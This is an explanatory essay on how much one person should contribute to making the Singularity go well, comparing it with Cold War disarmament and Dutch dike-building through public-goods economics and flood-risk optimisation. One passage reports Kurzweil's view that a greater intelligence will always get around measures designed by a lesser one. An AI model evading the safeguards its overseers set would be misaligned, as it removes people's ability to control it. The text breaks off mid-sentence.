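# Preparing for the Singularity compared with earlier public goods: how much should one person contribute?

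## The question and the ideas it needs

People who expect machines to overtake human intelligence disagree about how much money or work one person should give to help that go well. Fox (2006) argued in *Cold-War Disarmament Activism* that one need give nothing, since most people who wanted humanity to survive the Cold War gave nothing to the nuclear disarmament movement. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and minister, drew on Covid-19 and cited estimates that a society should spend from 1 to more than 8 per cent of its income on making AI less dangerous.

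Both could be right, since Fox wrote about a person and Leigh about a society. Fox sent his conclusion to a mailing list partly to find out how others would answer it. Determining whether the two views conflict requires some economics of shared goods and a little logic.

### The Singularity and existential risk

The Singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to drive technological change, usually by improving themselves. If each generation of machines designs a better one, their abilities could grow very fast. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, notes that the first such system, or whoever controls it, might have unprecedented power to improve the world or cause human extinction. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's annual survey, puts "AI building AI" first among the year's themes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI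 Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some are natural risks, which come from causes humans did not create, such as asteroids, eruptions and natural epidemics, but most of the worry now concerns risks that humans create. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, with AI accounting for 10 percentage points and engineered pandemics for 3. He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Insurers can calculate the risk of a house fire from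 past fires (about 1 house in 300 each year, on Leigh's figure), but these estimates are judgements because there is no comparable record of extinctions.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that nobody can keep others from using and that one person's use does not diminish. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside 2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same name, gives the classic example of a lighthouse. Its beam reaches every ship, including those whose owners paid nothing, and no ship uses up the light. Shipowners are therefore tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, but if they all do so, nobody builds the lighthouse.

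Within a country, the state can get around this by taxing people. Barrett points out, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), that no world government can tax countries, so goods that cross borders depend on voluntary contributions and tend to be undersupplied.

Leigh's lecture applies this reasoning to the survival of the species. He starts from a standard formula for welfare:

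W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

Here u(cₜ) is the benefit people get from what they consume at time t, the integral adds this up over all future time, ρ is a discount rate that gives later benefits less weight, and E means the expected value. The unusual term is Sₜ, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A war or a depression lowers c for some years before it recovers, whereas extinction sets S to 0 permanently and removes every later benefit from the sum. The size of that loss depends heavily on ρ. Leigh observes that at 5 per cent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now, and he doubts that most people would accept this.

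The spending estimates by the economist Charles Jones do not depend on valuing future generations. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount that people or governments pay to cut small risks of death, divided by the number of deaths they expect this to avert. If 1,000 people each pay 5,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, they together pay 5 million dollars to avert one expected death. A 1 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a calculation of this type can easily arrive at spending several per cent of world income.

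Leigh argues that societies spend so little on preventing catastrophe because one more unit of effort benefits society more than it benefits whoever makes it. With 8 billion people alive, someone who lowers everyone's risk by the same amount gets one eight-billionth of the benefit to the living. Countries also free-ride on one another's laboratory safety and AI controls. People not yet born cannot vote or pay. Companies profit from more capable technology, but much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to their rivals and to later generations. Uncertainty adds to the problem because policymakers may underestimate the probability of a catastrophe, and a government that prevents one has nothing to show its voters. Leigh applies the same argument to attention, since a single voter gains almost nothing from studying the risk.

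Of these causes, only the ones about later generations depend on caring about people who do not yet exist. Free riding between countries would remain even if we counted only people alive today, so the argument is stronger than its talk of billions of future lives might suggest. But the argument is only that the total contribution is too small. How much of the shortfall one person should make up is a separate question that depends on the kind of public good.

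### Kinds of public good

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is simply the sum of what everyone puts in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside the sum. With X for the amount available to everybody and x₁ to xₙ for the contributions of n people:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

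Suppose three neighbours put in 5, 2 and 1 hours. The sum rule gives 8, the weakest-link rule gives the minimum, 1, and the best-shot rule gives the maximum, 5. If the least active neighbour adds an hour, the sum rises to 9 and the minimum doubles to 2, while the maximum stays at 5. If the most active neighbour adds the hour instead, the sum still rises to 9 and the maximum rises to 6, but the minimum stays at 1. How much an extra hour adds, if anything, depends on the rule and on who contributes it.

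Real cases often fall in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the earlier article, gives a form that covers the ground between the sum and the minimum:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

with the contributions in order from smallest to largest. If every weight w is 1, this is the sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and all others 0, it is the weakest link. Weights that fall off gradually describe a good to which everyone's effort adds something but the laggards' effort adds most.

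The rules also change how strongly people are tempted to free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule nobody can free-ride, because the total never exceeds one's own contribution. Giving more than a neighbour also adds nothing to the total. Two people will therefore match each other up to the point where the less willing one stops. In Hirshleifer's corrected diagram, the ideal amount is somewhat above that point, so the shortfall is moderate. They could also settle at a lower level if each expected little of the other. Under the best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts, so everyone would like somebody else to make it, and the shortfall is worse than under the sum rule.

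Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people who contributed in turn. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot, as the theory predicts. Hirshleifer had already used the idea to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. He argued that when a community's survival depends on each person doing their duty, conditions are close to those of the weakest link. So what people gave in a past emergency reflects the structure of the emergency as well as their generosity.

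Barrett's scheme, which Grace reproduces from his book, keeps the three rules under slightly different names and adds two kinds of public good that have no natural formula based on contributions. Most of the everyday examples below are simple illustrations, but driving on one side of the road is Barrett's.

| Kind | Supply depends on | Everyday example | Barrett's global examples | Need for shared funding |
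|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Clearing litter from a park | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Keeping the shared door of a block of flats locked | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | In some cases |
| Single best effort | The largest effort | Bringing a good map on a group walk | Asteroid defence, knowledge | When countries supply it jointly |
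| Mutual restraint | Everyone refraining from something | Quiet in a library | Non-use of nuclear weapons, test bans | No |
| Coordination | Everyone doing the same thing | Driving on one side of the road | Standards for measuring time | No |

The last column matters for anyone who wants to reason about donations. Quiet in a library costs its readers nothing but their silence, and counting their gifts of money would be an odd way to find out whether they had done their part. (Grace sorts different parts of AI safety under different headings.)

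Barrett and Hirshleifer seem to disagree about single-best-effort goods, mostly because they measure different things. Hirshleifer finds that these goods suffer most from free riding, while Grace, following Barrett, expects asteroid defence, which is one of them, to be among the easier public goods to get. Barrett's chapter considers goods that come all at once or not at all. Let C be the cost and B₁ the benefit to the country that gains most. If B₁ is greater than C, that country has reason to pay for the whole good, whatever the others do. If C is greater than B₁ but smaller than the benefits to all countries together, no country will act alone, and they must agree on contributions, as European countries did by treaty in 1953 to build the physics laboratory CERN. Hirshleifer compares the amount people supply with the ideal amount, and a country that pays out of self-interest has no reason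 to supply more than suits itself. In *Why Cooperate?*, another review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) expects some undersupply even where B₁ exceeds C, because each government able to pay would rather that another did.

### Three quantities in one village

A village of 100 households needs a well that costs 10,000 dollars. Clean water would be worth 200 dollars to each household, or 20,000 dollars to the village. The cost, C, is more than the largest single benefit but less than the total, so no household will pay for the well alone.

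The village should spend 10,000 dollars on the well, because the well is worth twice that. A household's fair share, the amount each would have to give if everyone did their part, is 100 dollars, at least if the households are equally well off. Neither figure determines what one more contribution achieves. If the fund holds 9,900 dollars, a gift of 100 dollars completes the well and brings the village water worth 20,000 dollars. The same gift achieves nothing if the fund holds 4,000 dollars and nobody else intends to give, or if the fund is already full.

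A household usually does not know which of these situations it is in. Let p be the probability that its 100 dollars makes the difference, and suppose the fund gives no refunds. A household that thinks only of itself will give if p × 200 exceeds 100, so p must be above 1/2. For the village, the gift is worthwhile if p × 20,000 exceeds 100, so p must be above 1/200. Between those two probabilities, keeping the money is better for the household but worse for the village.

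Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of money or work, given what others are already doing. People who compare causes often judge it by neglectedness, which is how little anyone is already doing about a problem. Neglect usually raises marginal value. Once the well exists, for example, someone has to clear it of silt. The first hour of clearing each week keeps the water drinkable and the tenth does almost nothing, so an hour does the most good where nobody has yet put one in. The half-empty fund is an exception, because a well is no use until the village can pay for all of it, and a gift to a nearly empty fund is less likely to be the one that completes it.

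If 40 households refuse, the other 60 could still pay for the well at about 167 dollars each, and each would come out ahead. Their fair share is still 100 dollars each, and whether they owe the extra 67 is a moral question.

Leigh's percentages are the same kind of quantity as the village's 10,000 dollars. Fox described comparing costs and benefits, weighted by uncertainty, which sounds like the marginal value of a gift, but his evidence was what most people had actually given. The amount most people give is a fourth quantity, and it may differ from any of the other three.

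### The form of an argument from analogy

Both men argue from a past case, the one they know about, to a present case, the one they want to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form, which for present purposes comes to this:

1. The past case had features A and B, and outcome C.
2. The present case has features A and B.
3. So expect outcome C in the present case.

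The premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it, and the strength of that support varies enormously. One of the encyclopedia's examples of very weak support is an argument the philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis, and that several have moons, and he concluded that they may well have living creatures too. The similarities were real, but a moon and a daily rotation do little to produce life. An analogy is stronger when A and B helped to cause C, and weaker when the two cases differ in something else that helped to cause it.

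C also stands for different things in Leigh and Fox. For Leigh, it is a judgement about a budget, namely what it was worth giving up to limit deaths from Covid. For Fox, it is how people acted, together with the fact that the danger later receded. How people acted can be a poor guide to what to give, even when things turned out well. Suppose one rich family paid for a village's well, and the other 99 households gave nothing but still got water. A second village of the same size that needs a well but has no rich family would learn very little about what to give from what the 99 gave.

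## Cold War disarmament: the argument that most people need not contribute

In May 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the safety of future AI at a small charity called the Singularity Institute, ended a conference speech by telling his audience that they could either work towards a Singularity that went well for humans or enjoy the conference and go back to their televisions. On 28 June Fox gave the members of SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, an argument that most people need not contribute to that work.

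The speech reminded Fox of essays he had read in the 1980s by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote that people had a moral duty to work for nuclear disarmament. He took part of the comparison from Michael Anissimov, a writer who urged people to prepare for the Singularity. Anissimov had pointed out that humanity first knowingly faced extinction during the Cold War. Nuclear scientists were among the first to warn of the danger and work against it, and Fox saw computer specialists in the same position in 2006. The nuclear danger later "suddenly went way down", though he granted that it had not disappeared.

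### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, Fox's reasoning runs like this:

1. During the Cold War humanity faced a danger of extinction, and well-informed people urged everyone to help avert it.
2. Most people who wanted humanity to survive gave nothing to the disarmament movement.
3. The danger then fell sharply.
4. Disarmament might actually have made nuclear war more likely.
5. So the people who gave nothing acted reasonably.
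6. The Singularity resembles the Cold War in the ways that matter.
7. So one need not give time or money to making the Singularity go well.

Fox's conclusion depends on the assumption that the people who gave nothing acted reasonably, but he never states it. He does acknowledge that analogies are "always imperfect", and he asks only what would follow if this one held.

To argue that disarmament could backfire, Fox relied on Robert Aumann, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for work on game theory. Aumann had credited the peace to aircraft that carried nuclear weapons in the air around the clock. On this view, each superpower held back because it knew the other could still destroy it after being attacked. A movement that weakened one side's ability to strike back might have made a first strike more tempting. Fox admired Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who campaigned for disarmament, but thought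 that following Rotblat's advice might have raised the probability of war.

That is a serious reason for not giving, and it has nothing to do with how many people gave. How much it can justify depends on the odds. Let d be the amount by which the movement would change the probability of war, and q the chance that it would change it in the wrong direction. The expected reduction in risk is then

d × (1 − q) − d × q = d × (1 − 2q)

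Suppose that d is 1 percentage point and that a war would kill a billion people. A movement certain to help would save 10 million expected lives. If it had a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm instead, it would still save 2 million, or two for each of a million activists. The expected benefit vanishes only when the chance of harm reaches 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but doubt about whether a movement helps or harms has to be nearly complete before it justifies doing nothing. Even someone who thought help and harm equally likely would have had a reason to pay for research into which policy was safer.

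Fox also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that nobody can know how to make such machines friendly. He advised promoting democracy, human rights, progress and prosperity, and hoping for the best. Fox remarks that this would have been good advice during the Cold War too.

Kurzweil was pessimistic because he believed that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures designed by a lesser one. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes this argument in *two questions for Ray Kurzweil* (2006), a message to the organisers of a conference. He asks whether designers could avoid the problem by building machines that value human happiness and so have no motive to get around such measures. Cold War marches have no bearing on whether Kurzweil or Hibbard was right, because the answer depends on the machines.

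Kurzweil's view still leaves people with work to do, since somebody has to spread democracy and prosperity. He believed that such general progress had already removed one danger. In *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley* (Kurzweil 2006), he attributes the fall of the Soviet Union to new communication networks. If he was right, many people who never thought about disarmament helped to end the Cold War by building telephone and computer systems. That would support Fox's conclusion, although it relies on a single cause for an event that had many.

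Anissimov drew the opposite lesson. According to Fox, he warned against treating the Singularity as merely a fact about the future rather than a reason to act. In remarks collected on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Anissimov* page, he says that people create the future, and that an existential risk deserves concern even if it is very unlikely, because there is so much to lose. The New Atlantis, a magazine of technology and society, reports that he later asked his readers to give at least 5 per cent of their income to reducing existential risk or find a job doing so. At least one commenter compared him to a failed prophet of doomsday.

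### What the movement achieved

The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, thinks it accomplished a great deal. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (Wittner 2023), he credits arms control treaties with helping to prevent nuclear war and public pressure with bringing about the treaties. If he is wrong and the movement had no effect, the people who ignored it lost nothing by doing so.

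Wittner's best-documented case is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki set off a wave of public concern that faded as the Cold War began. Wittner describes a second, larger wave in the 1950s and early 1960s, when governments were testing ever bigger weapons. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a leader of the American disarmament group SANE, helped write President Kennedy's June 1963 speech at American University. In Wittner's account, reprinted by ZNetwork, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev immediately welcomed the speech. Negotiations opened in Moscow in July, and the two superpowers and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also gives protest much of the credit for the treaty.

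The treaty did not end the arms race. Governments moved their tests underground, and pressure for a complete ban weakened because the public had worried most about fallout.

The next wave came around 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, launched the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that the campaign won over nearly all peace groups, mainstream churches, professional bodies and unions, and that the Democratic Party put a freeze in its presidential platform. Polls found up to 80 per cent of Americans in favour, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

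Far fewer people marched. Estimates of the crowd at the largest American march, in New York in June 1982, run from about half a million to a million, in a country of some 230 million. So Fox was right that most supporters gave little time. But answering an opinion poll or voting takes almost no time, and politicians take notice of both, so counting only donors and marchers leaves out much of what the public contributed.

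Wittner's publisher makes the largest claim, saying in its summary of his volume on the years since 1971 that the movement "saved the world from nuclear annihilation". Wittner himself says the conventional explanation is deterrence, the idea that governments held back because they feared retaliation, and he presents the movement as the ingredient missing from that explanation. In a 2014 letter to *Physics Today*, Swegle instead credited officials in the Reagan and Bush administrations with the "heavy lifting of ending the Cold War". He was objecting to an article that praised four men on the Soviet side. Another letter, in Physics Today's *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, says that the credibility of American technology helped release the forces behind Soviet reform. Both letters are short, and neither measures the movement's effect.

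The political scientist John Mueller goes further. Schneier (2009), in *John Mueller on Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes him comparing disarmament to curing a fever by destroying the thermometer. Mueller grants that the comparison is a little unfair, but his advice is to "just let it happen". If weapons are a symptom of hostility, arsenals will shrink once relations improve, and campaigns against the weapons are mostly wasted effort. This explanation suits Fox best, but it leaves open what improves relations and whether the movement helped.

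The dates help somewhat in judging between these accounts. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, also by Wittner, describes a steep decline in the movement from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Yet governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, and the superpowers signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when the movement was weak. Perhaps the protests of the early 1960s had a delayed effect, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists implies by tracing these agreements back to them. The two governments may also have wanted limits for their own reasons. The 1963 treaty is better evidence of the movement's influence because one can trace a campaigner's work to a president's speech and from there to the talks.

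The Carnegie Endowment (2008), a foreign policy institute, published the more modest assessment that campaigners had "some effect" but that American policymakers treated complete nuclear disarmament as taboo. That seems about right as far as policy goes. It is much harder to establish whether the movement reduced the probability of nuclear war, and by how much, because the war did not happen and we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without the movement.

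The third step of Fox's argument is also less convincing now than it was in 2006, when many people would have agreed that the nuclear danger had fallen and stayed low. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A modest revival* (2007) described a movement that had been stagnant since the end of the Cold War. By 2023, Wittner wrote that governments had scrapped disarmament treaties and begun a new arms race, and that leaders of nuclear states had publicly threatened war. A ban treaty entered into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear powers had signed it. Wittner argues that the danger returned because popular pressure declined. If he is right, the people who stopped contributing after the Cold War made a mistake, the full consequences of which are still unknown.

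### What people can learn from having survived

Our survival does not show that the danger cannot have been very great, because people can only look back on a catastrophe if it left somebody alive. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation limit what anyone can observe.

If a nuclear war would kill everybody, survivors cannot tell how likely it was from the mere fact that it didn't happen. Suppose the risk of such a war over the 45 years of the Cold War was 10 per cent in one world (about 0.23 per cent a year) and 50 per cent in another (about 1.5 per cent a year). If each world's history ran 100 times, the safer world would survive 90 times on average and the more dangerous one 50 times. People in all 140 of those histories would look back and find no war, because a war would have left no survivors. To tell which world they lived in, they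 would need other evidence, such as how often a false alarm nearly led to a launch.

Does survival then count for nothing? People who think carefully about this disagree. Take a woman who in 1945 considers the two worlds equally likely, so that she puts the risk of war at 30 per cent. She might well have died, and she can treat her survival like any other piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she lives in the safer world rises to

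(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

and her estimate of the risk she has run falls from 30 per cent to about 24. Against this, some argue that anyone who looks back was bound to find that humanity had survived, whichever world they were in. They would leave the estimate at 30 per cent. The argument is more plausible for someone born after the danger had passed, who could not have looked back at all if the war had happened.

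Whoever is right, humanity's survival is only weak evidence for Fox's argument. A 24 per cent chance of killing everybody is still an appalling risk, and anyone who thought the risk was that high in 1945 would have had good reason to help reduce it.

The example exaggerates the effect for nuclear war, which would probably have left some survivors. If so, some people looking back would see ruins, so seeing none is better evidence that the risk was low. The distortion is greatest for disasters that kill everyone, which is the outcome Fox and Anissimov had in mind.

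Even if better evidence showed that the risk had been only 10 per cent, giving nothing might still have been a mistake. A family that cancels its fire insurance and never has a fire has saved money, but the decision was good only if the premium was too high for the risk. Judging the people who ignored the disarmament movement likewise means comparing what they would have had to give up to contribute with what they could have expected their contribution to achieve at the time.

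They also may have been relying on other people's contributions. If the movement helped keep the peace, those who stayed at home were free riding on those who marched. If Aumann was right and deterrence kept the peace, the taxpayers of both superpowers had to pay for the bombers. The Cold War would then be a case of very large compulsory contributions to survival, and a poor model for giving nothing. If luck kept the peace, everyone took a risk that happened to turn out well.

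### Why most people gave nothing

If most people had considered helping and decided it was not worthwhile, their inaction would be some guide to what was reasonable. Wittner's explanations for the movement's declines suggest that many were inactive for other reasons. Waging Nonviolence's *mass mobilization stopped nuclear war* describes people in the late 1940s as still fearing nuclear weapons but having little hope of getting rid of them, and as afraid of being labeled subversives if they spoke up. After the 1963 treaty, the public became complacent. The Peace Magazine article adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning and that others turned to opposing the Vietnam War.

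Some of these reasons are worse than others. People who had little hope had at least estimated what a contribution would achieve, even if their estimate was too gloomy. People who feared for their careers had something real to lose, and few would blame a teacher for keeping quiet in 1950. But neither reason applies to someone in 2006 deciding whether to give $50 to an AI charity. Complacency is a reason not to contribute only if the danger really has passed.

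Forsberg, who founded the Freeze, came to much the same view of her own campaign. In *Gone Nuclear... How the World Lost Its Way*, she attributes part of the public's later indifference to success, because governments had eliminated more than half of the arsenals, including the weapons most likely to start a war. When progress on a danger makes people stop worrying about it, they give less partly because earlier giving worked, and someone who looks only at the later period will wrongly conclude that the problem solved itself.

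Economic theory also suggests that, because of free riding, most people would give little to disarmament even if larger contributions were well worth making. Fox therefore cannot use low giving to decide whether giving more was worthwhile.

### A movement of millions and a handful of researchers

By the 1980s the disarmament movement had millions of supporters worldwide, but the work Yudkowsky later asked for had very few. Beard and Torres's history of existential risk research, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, published in the early 2020s, dates the whole field to the previous two decades. A few years after Fox's post, the Singularity Institute, in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, was raising a sum that would hardly pay for a large march. It quoted the investor Peter Thiel, a donor, who praised its work on a "shoestring budget" and said he always looked for places where a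 small amount of money could make a big difference.

The difference in scale matters because of diminishing returns. Suppose that doubling the number of people working on a problem always adds the same amount of progress. One more person then adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number already working on it. If two problems are equally important and equally easy to make progress on, a newcomer to a field of 100 adds about 10,000 times as much as a newcomer to a movement of a million. So a person could have been right to leave disarmament to others in 1983 but wrong to leave AI to others in 2006.

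Both conditions can be disputed. People may neglect a problem because they have looked at it and found nothing useful to do, which was roughly Kurzweil's opinion of technical work on friendly machines. Returns also do not always diminish from the start. A government can ignore a hundred marchers, so one more probably changes nothing. Research depends less on numbers, since a hundred researchers may discover something even if the public is not interested.

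Disarmament and preparing for the Singularity also aim at different kinds of public good. Barrett classes test bans and the non-use of nuclear weapons as mutual restraint, to which citizens contribute mainly by pressing governments to hold back. In 2006 the people who worried about AI mostly wanted someone to work out how to build a safe machine. Barrett classes knowledge of this kind as a single best effort good, which a small group can produce for everyone. So a low rate of giving to a campaign for restraint is poor evidence about how much to spend on research.

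Even in the Cold War, a few people in the right positions could achieve more than a large number of ordinary citizens. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues in informal talks that anti-missile systems would fail against a determined attacker and would speed up the arms race. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government of this, and in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting such systems. The average citizen's contribution would have been a poor guide to how much either man should do. Fox compared computer specialists, many of whom were reading his post, to the nuclear scientists. By that analogy, their closest Cold War counterparts were the scientists who had "actively" worked to avert the danger, yet he was advising them to do what everybody else did.

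None of this obliged anyone to send money to the Singularity Institute. In a blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), one writer accepted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think giving to the Institute was a strong opportunity to do good. He planned to learn more and attend that year's Singularity Summit, and said his view might change in either direction. His reason for not giving concerned what the Institute would do with additional money, which a donor who disagreed could dispute.

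## Dutch flood defence: a threat with compulsory shares

For about a thousand years, people on low-lying Dutch land have owed a fixed share of the work or money needed to keep the water out, and have risked punishment for withholding it. Joining the disarmament movement, by contrast, was voluntary. Salon's *How previous civilizations thwarted extinction in the face of existential crises* (2021) treats the Dutch dikes as a precedent for existential crises in general. Writers on the Singularity do not seem to have used the case, so the comparison here is a new test.

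### A stretch of dike for each farmer

*Sustainability of Dutch Water Boards* (Dolfing and Snellen, 1999) describes the agreements under which farmers built the early dikes. Each agreement specified the dike's route, height and width, the area it protected, and the households that had to maintain it. At first, only farmers whose land touched the dike had to maintain it, although everyone behind it got the same protection.

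After about 1100, communities began to set up water boards, public bodies that looked after dikes and drainage and could make and enforce their own rules. Unlike an irrigation scheme, which can stop delivering water to a farmer who does no work, a board could not withhold a dike's protection from one farmer without also exposing the neighbours. The boards therefore relied on inspection and punishment.

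Inspectors usually came three times a year. At the end of winter they decided which repairs were necessary, in early summer they checked who had started, and in late October, before the winter storms, they inspected the result. A farmer's first offence usually brought a warning or a token fine, and the fine doubled or tripled if he offended again. If he had still not done the work in October, the chairman and his assistants could stay at the nearest inn and eat and drink at his expense until he finished it.

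Some laws took away the land of people who neglected the dike. The Saxon Mirror, a medieval German law book, assigned each village by the water its own part of the dike. According to the Middle Dutch version in DBNL's *Van de dorpen de dyke ende dam bewaren sollen weder de vloet*, anyone who had a duty to repair the dike and ignored the alarm when it broke forfeited his land behind it. Dolfing and Snellen explain that a water board would rather keep a negligent farmer and force him to work, because driving him out would leave his stretch untended and fewer neighbours to share the burden. Forfeiture makes more sense where someone else is ready to take over the land and its duties.

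The penalties often failed. Dolfing and Snellen found that the same offences recurred year after year, partly because inspectors seldom caught anyone in the act and partly because local officials sympathised with their neighbours.

### From the lowest stretch to a common fund

The dike was a weakest-link good because individuals each maintained their own stretch. If ten farmers each maintain a tenth of it, nine at 3 metres and one at 1 metre, a sea that rises above 1 metre floods all ten farms. Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link rule with a similar imaginary case, a low-lying island called Anarchia.

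Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a careful owner on Anarchia could build a dike round his own land and ignore his neighbours. If two people each own half of a square island, an owner who does this must build the equivalent of three sides of the island, instead of two as his share of an outer dike. That ratio grows with the number of owners. If 100 farmers have equal square fields in a ten-by-ten grid, a ring round one field is 4 times the length of a field, ten times an equal share of the outer dike, which is 0.4 times that length. Small farmers therefore had little choice but to depend on one another.

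The boards needed inspectors even though, in theory, nobody can free-ride on a weakest-link good. One reason is that a neglected dike may hold for years until a big storm, and the farmer saves himself work in the meantime. He also has reason to weigh that work only against the risk to his own fields, though his stretch protects everyone's. The historian Tim Soens studied the Flemish coast, where the sea kept taking land between the late 13th and late 16th centuries. He suggests that the losses may be partly due to the dispossession of peasants and the spread of large commercial farms on short leases. A tenant who expects to leave in five years has little reason to maintain the dike for longer than that.

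Towards the end of the Middle Ages, communities began handing their larger dikes over to the water boards, whose officials maintained them. Farmers then paid a levy instead of working on the dikes themselves. *Dutch regional water authorities* also describes this change, placing it after the Middle Ages. Each board estimated the coming year's costs and divided them among the communities in proportion to their land area, and each community divided its share among its farms in the same way. Boards excused farmers after a ruined harvest or an outbreak of cattle plague.

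The sea still comes in at the lowest point, but a board with a common fund can spend everyone's money on that point. If height costs the same everywhere, the effort of the ten farmers above would have paid for a dike of 2.8 metres all the way round. With x₁ to x₁₀ for their contributions, each measured as the height it would pay for on one stretch, the protection X changes from

X = min(x₁, …, x₁₀)  to  X = (x₁ + … + x₁₀) / 10

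which is aggregate effort. An extra guilder now helps whoever pays it. But the ordinary temptation to free-ride is back, because a farmer who pays nothing makes the whole dike a little lower instead of leaving a gap in front of his own house. A levy therefore needs somebody with the power to collect it, and a farmer who refused to pay could lose his property.

A levy also spreads the burden only within the authority's territory. Resource (2014), the magazine of Wageningen University, reports conflicts between the outermost polders (areas of reclaimed land), which had to maintain the sea dikes, and the inner polders, which benefited from them. The state took charge of dike maintenance at the end of the 18th century.

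### Small floods as a guide to large ones

On 1 February 1953 a storm flood broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Van Dantzig (1956) notes in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* that the water rose far above any level previously known in the country. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes just high enough to withstand the highest flood observed at each location.

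Ordinary people seem to reason in much the same way. Yudkowsky (2006) draws on research about floods in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. Kates concluded in 1962 that people on flood plains were "prisoners of their experience", because they didn't worry about losses greater than those from the floods they remembered. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that dams and levees make floods rarer but also make people careless. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened.

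That inference is reasonable but limited. The same chapter reports that people greatly overestimate how often rare causes of death occur, and that their errors follow newspaper coverage. People could therefore either underestimate or overestimate a danger that has never happened but often appears in films and headlines. The flood research gives people a good reason not to take comfort from a mild past, though it doesn't show how large a new danger is. It also weakens any argument from what most people gave to earlier causes, since their giving may reflect only the dangers they had lived through.

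### The best height for a dike

After the flood, the government appointed a Delta Commission, which asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig looked for the height that would minimise the total cost. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* gives a simplified version of his method, using the commission's figures for South Holland.

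He started from the record of high tides. In 1939 the engineer Wemelsfelder had studied tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 and found that each additional centimetre of height reduced the chance of the sea exceeding it by the same proportion. If a dike is h metres high, the probability that the sea rises above it in a given year is

P(h) = e^(−(h − A)/B)

with A = 1.96 metres and B = 0.33 metres. On these figures, 23 more centimetres halve the probability and 76 divide it by ten.

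Van Dantzig then assumed that a flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth D guilders, so the expected loss each year is P × D. A fund can cover these losses forever if it holds P × D / r, where r is the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth. Growth is subtracted because the country has more to lose as it gets richer.

Raising the dike from its present height h₀ costs a fixed sum I₀ to begin the work, plus k guilders for each metre. The total to minimise is therefore

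T(h) = I₀ + k(h − h₀) + (D/r) × e^(−(h − A)/B)

As h increases, the middle term grows steadily and the last term shrinks, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which means that a little more height costs exactly what it saves:

k = D × P / (B × r), so P = k × B × r / D and h = A − B × ln P

For South Holland, D was 24.2 billion guilders, r was 1.5 per cent, k was 40.1 million guilders a metre, I₀ was 110 million guilders and h₀ was 3.25 metres. The best flood probability is then about 8 in a million a year, or 1 in 125,000, and the best height is 5.83 metres. The formulas also give the value of one more centimetre at any height:

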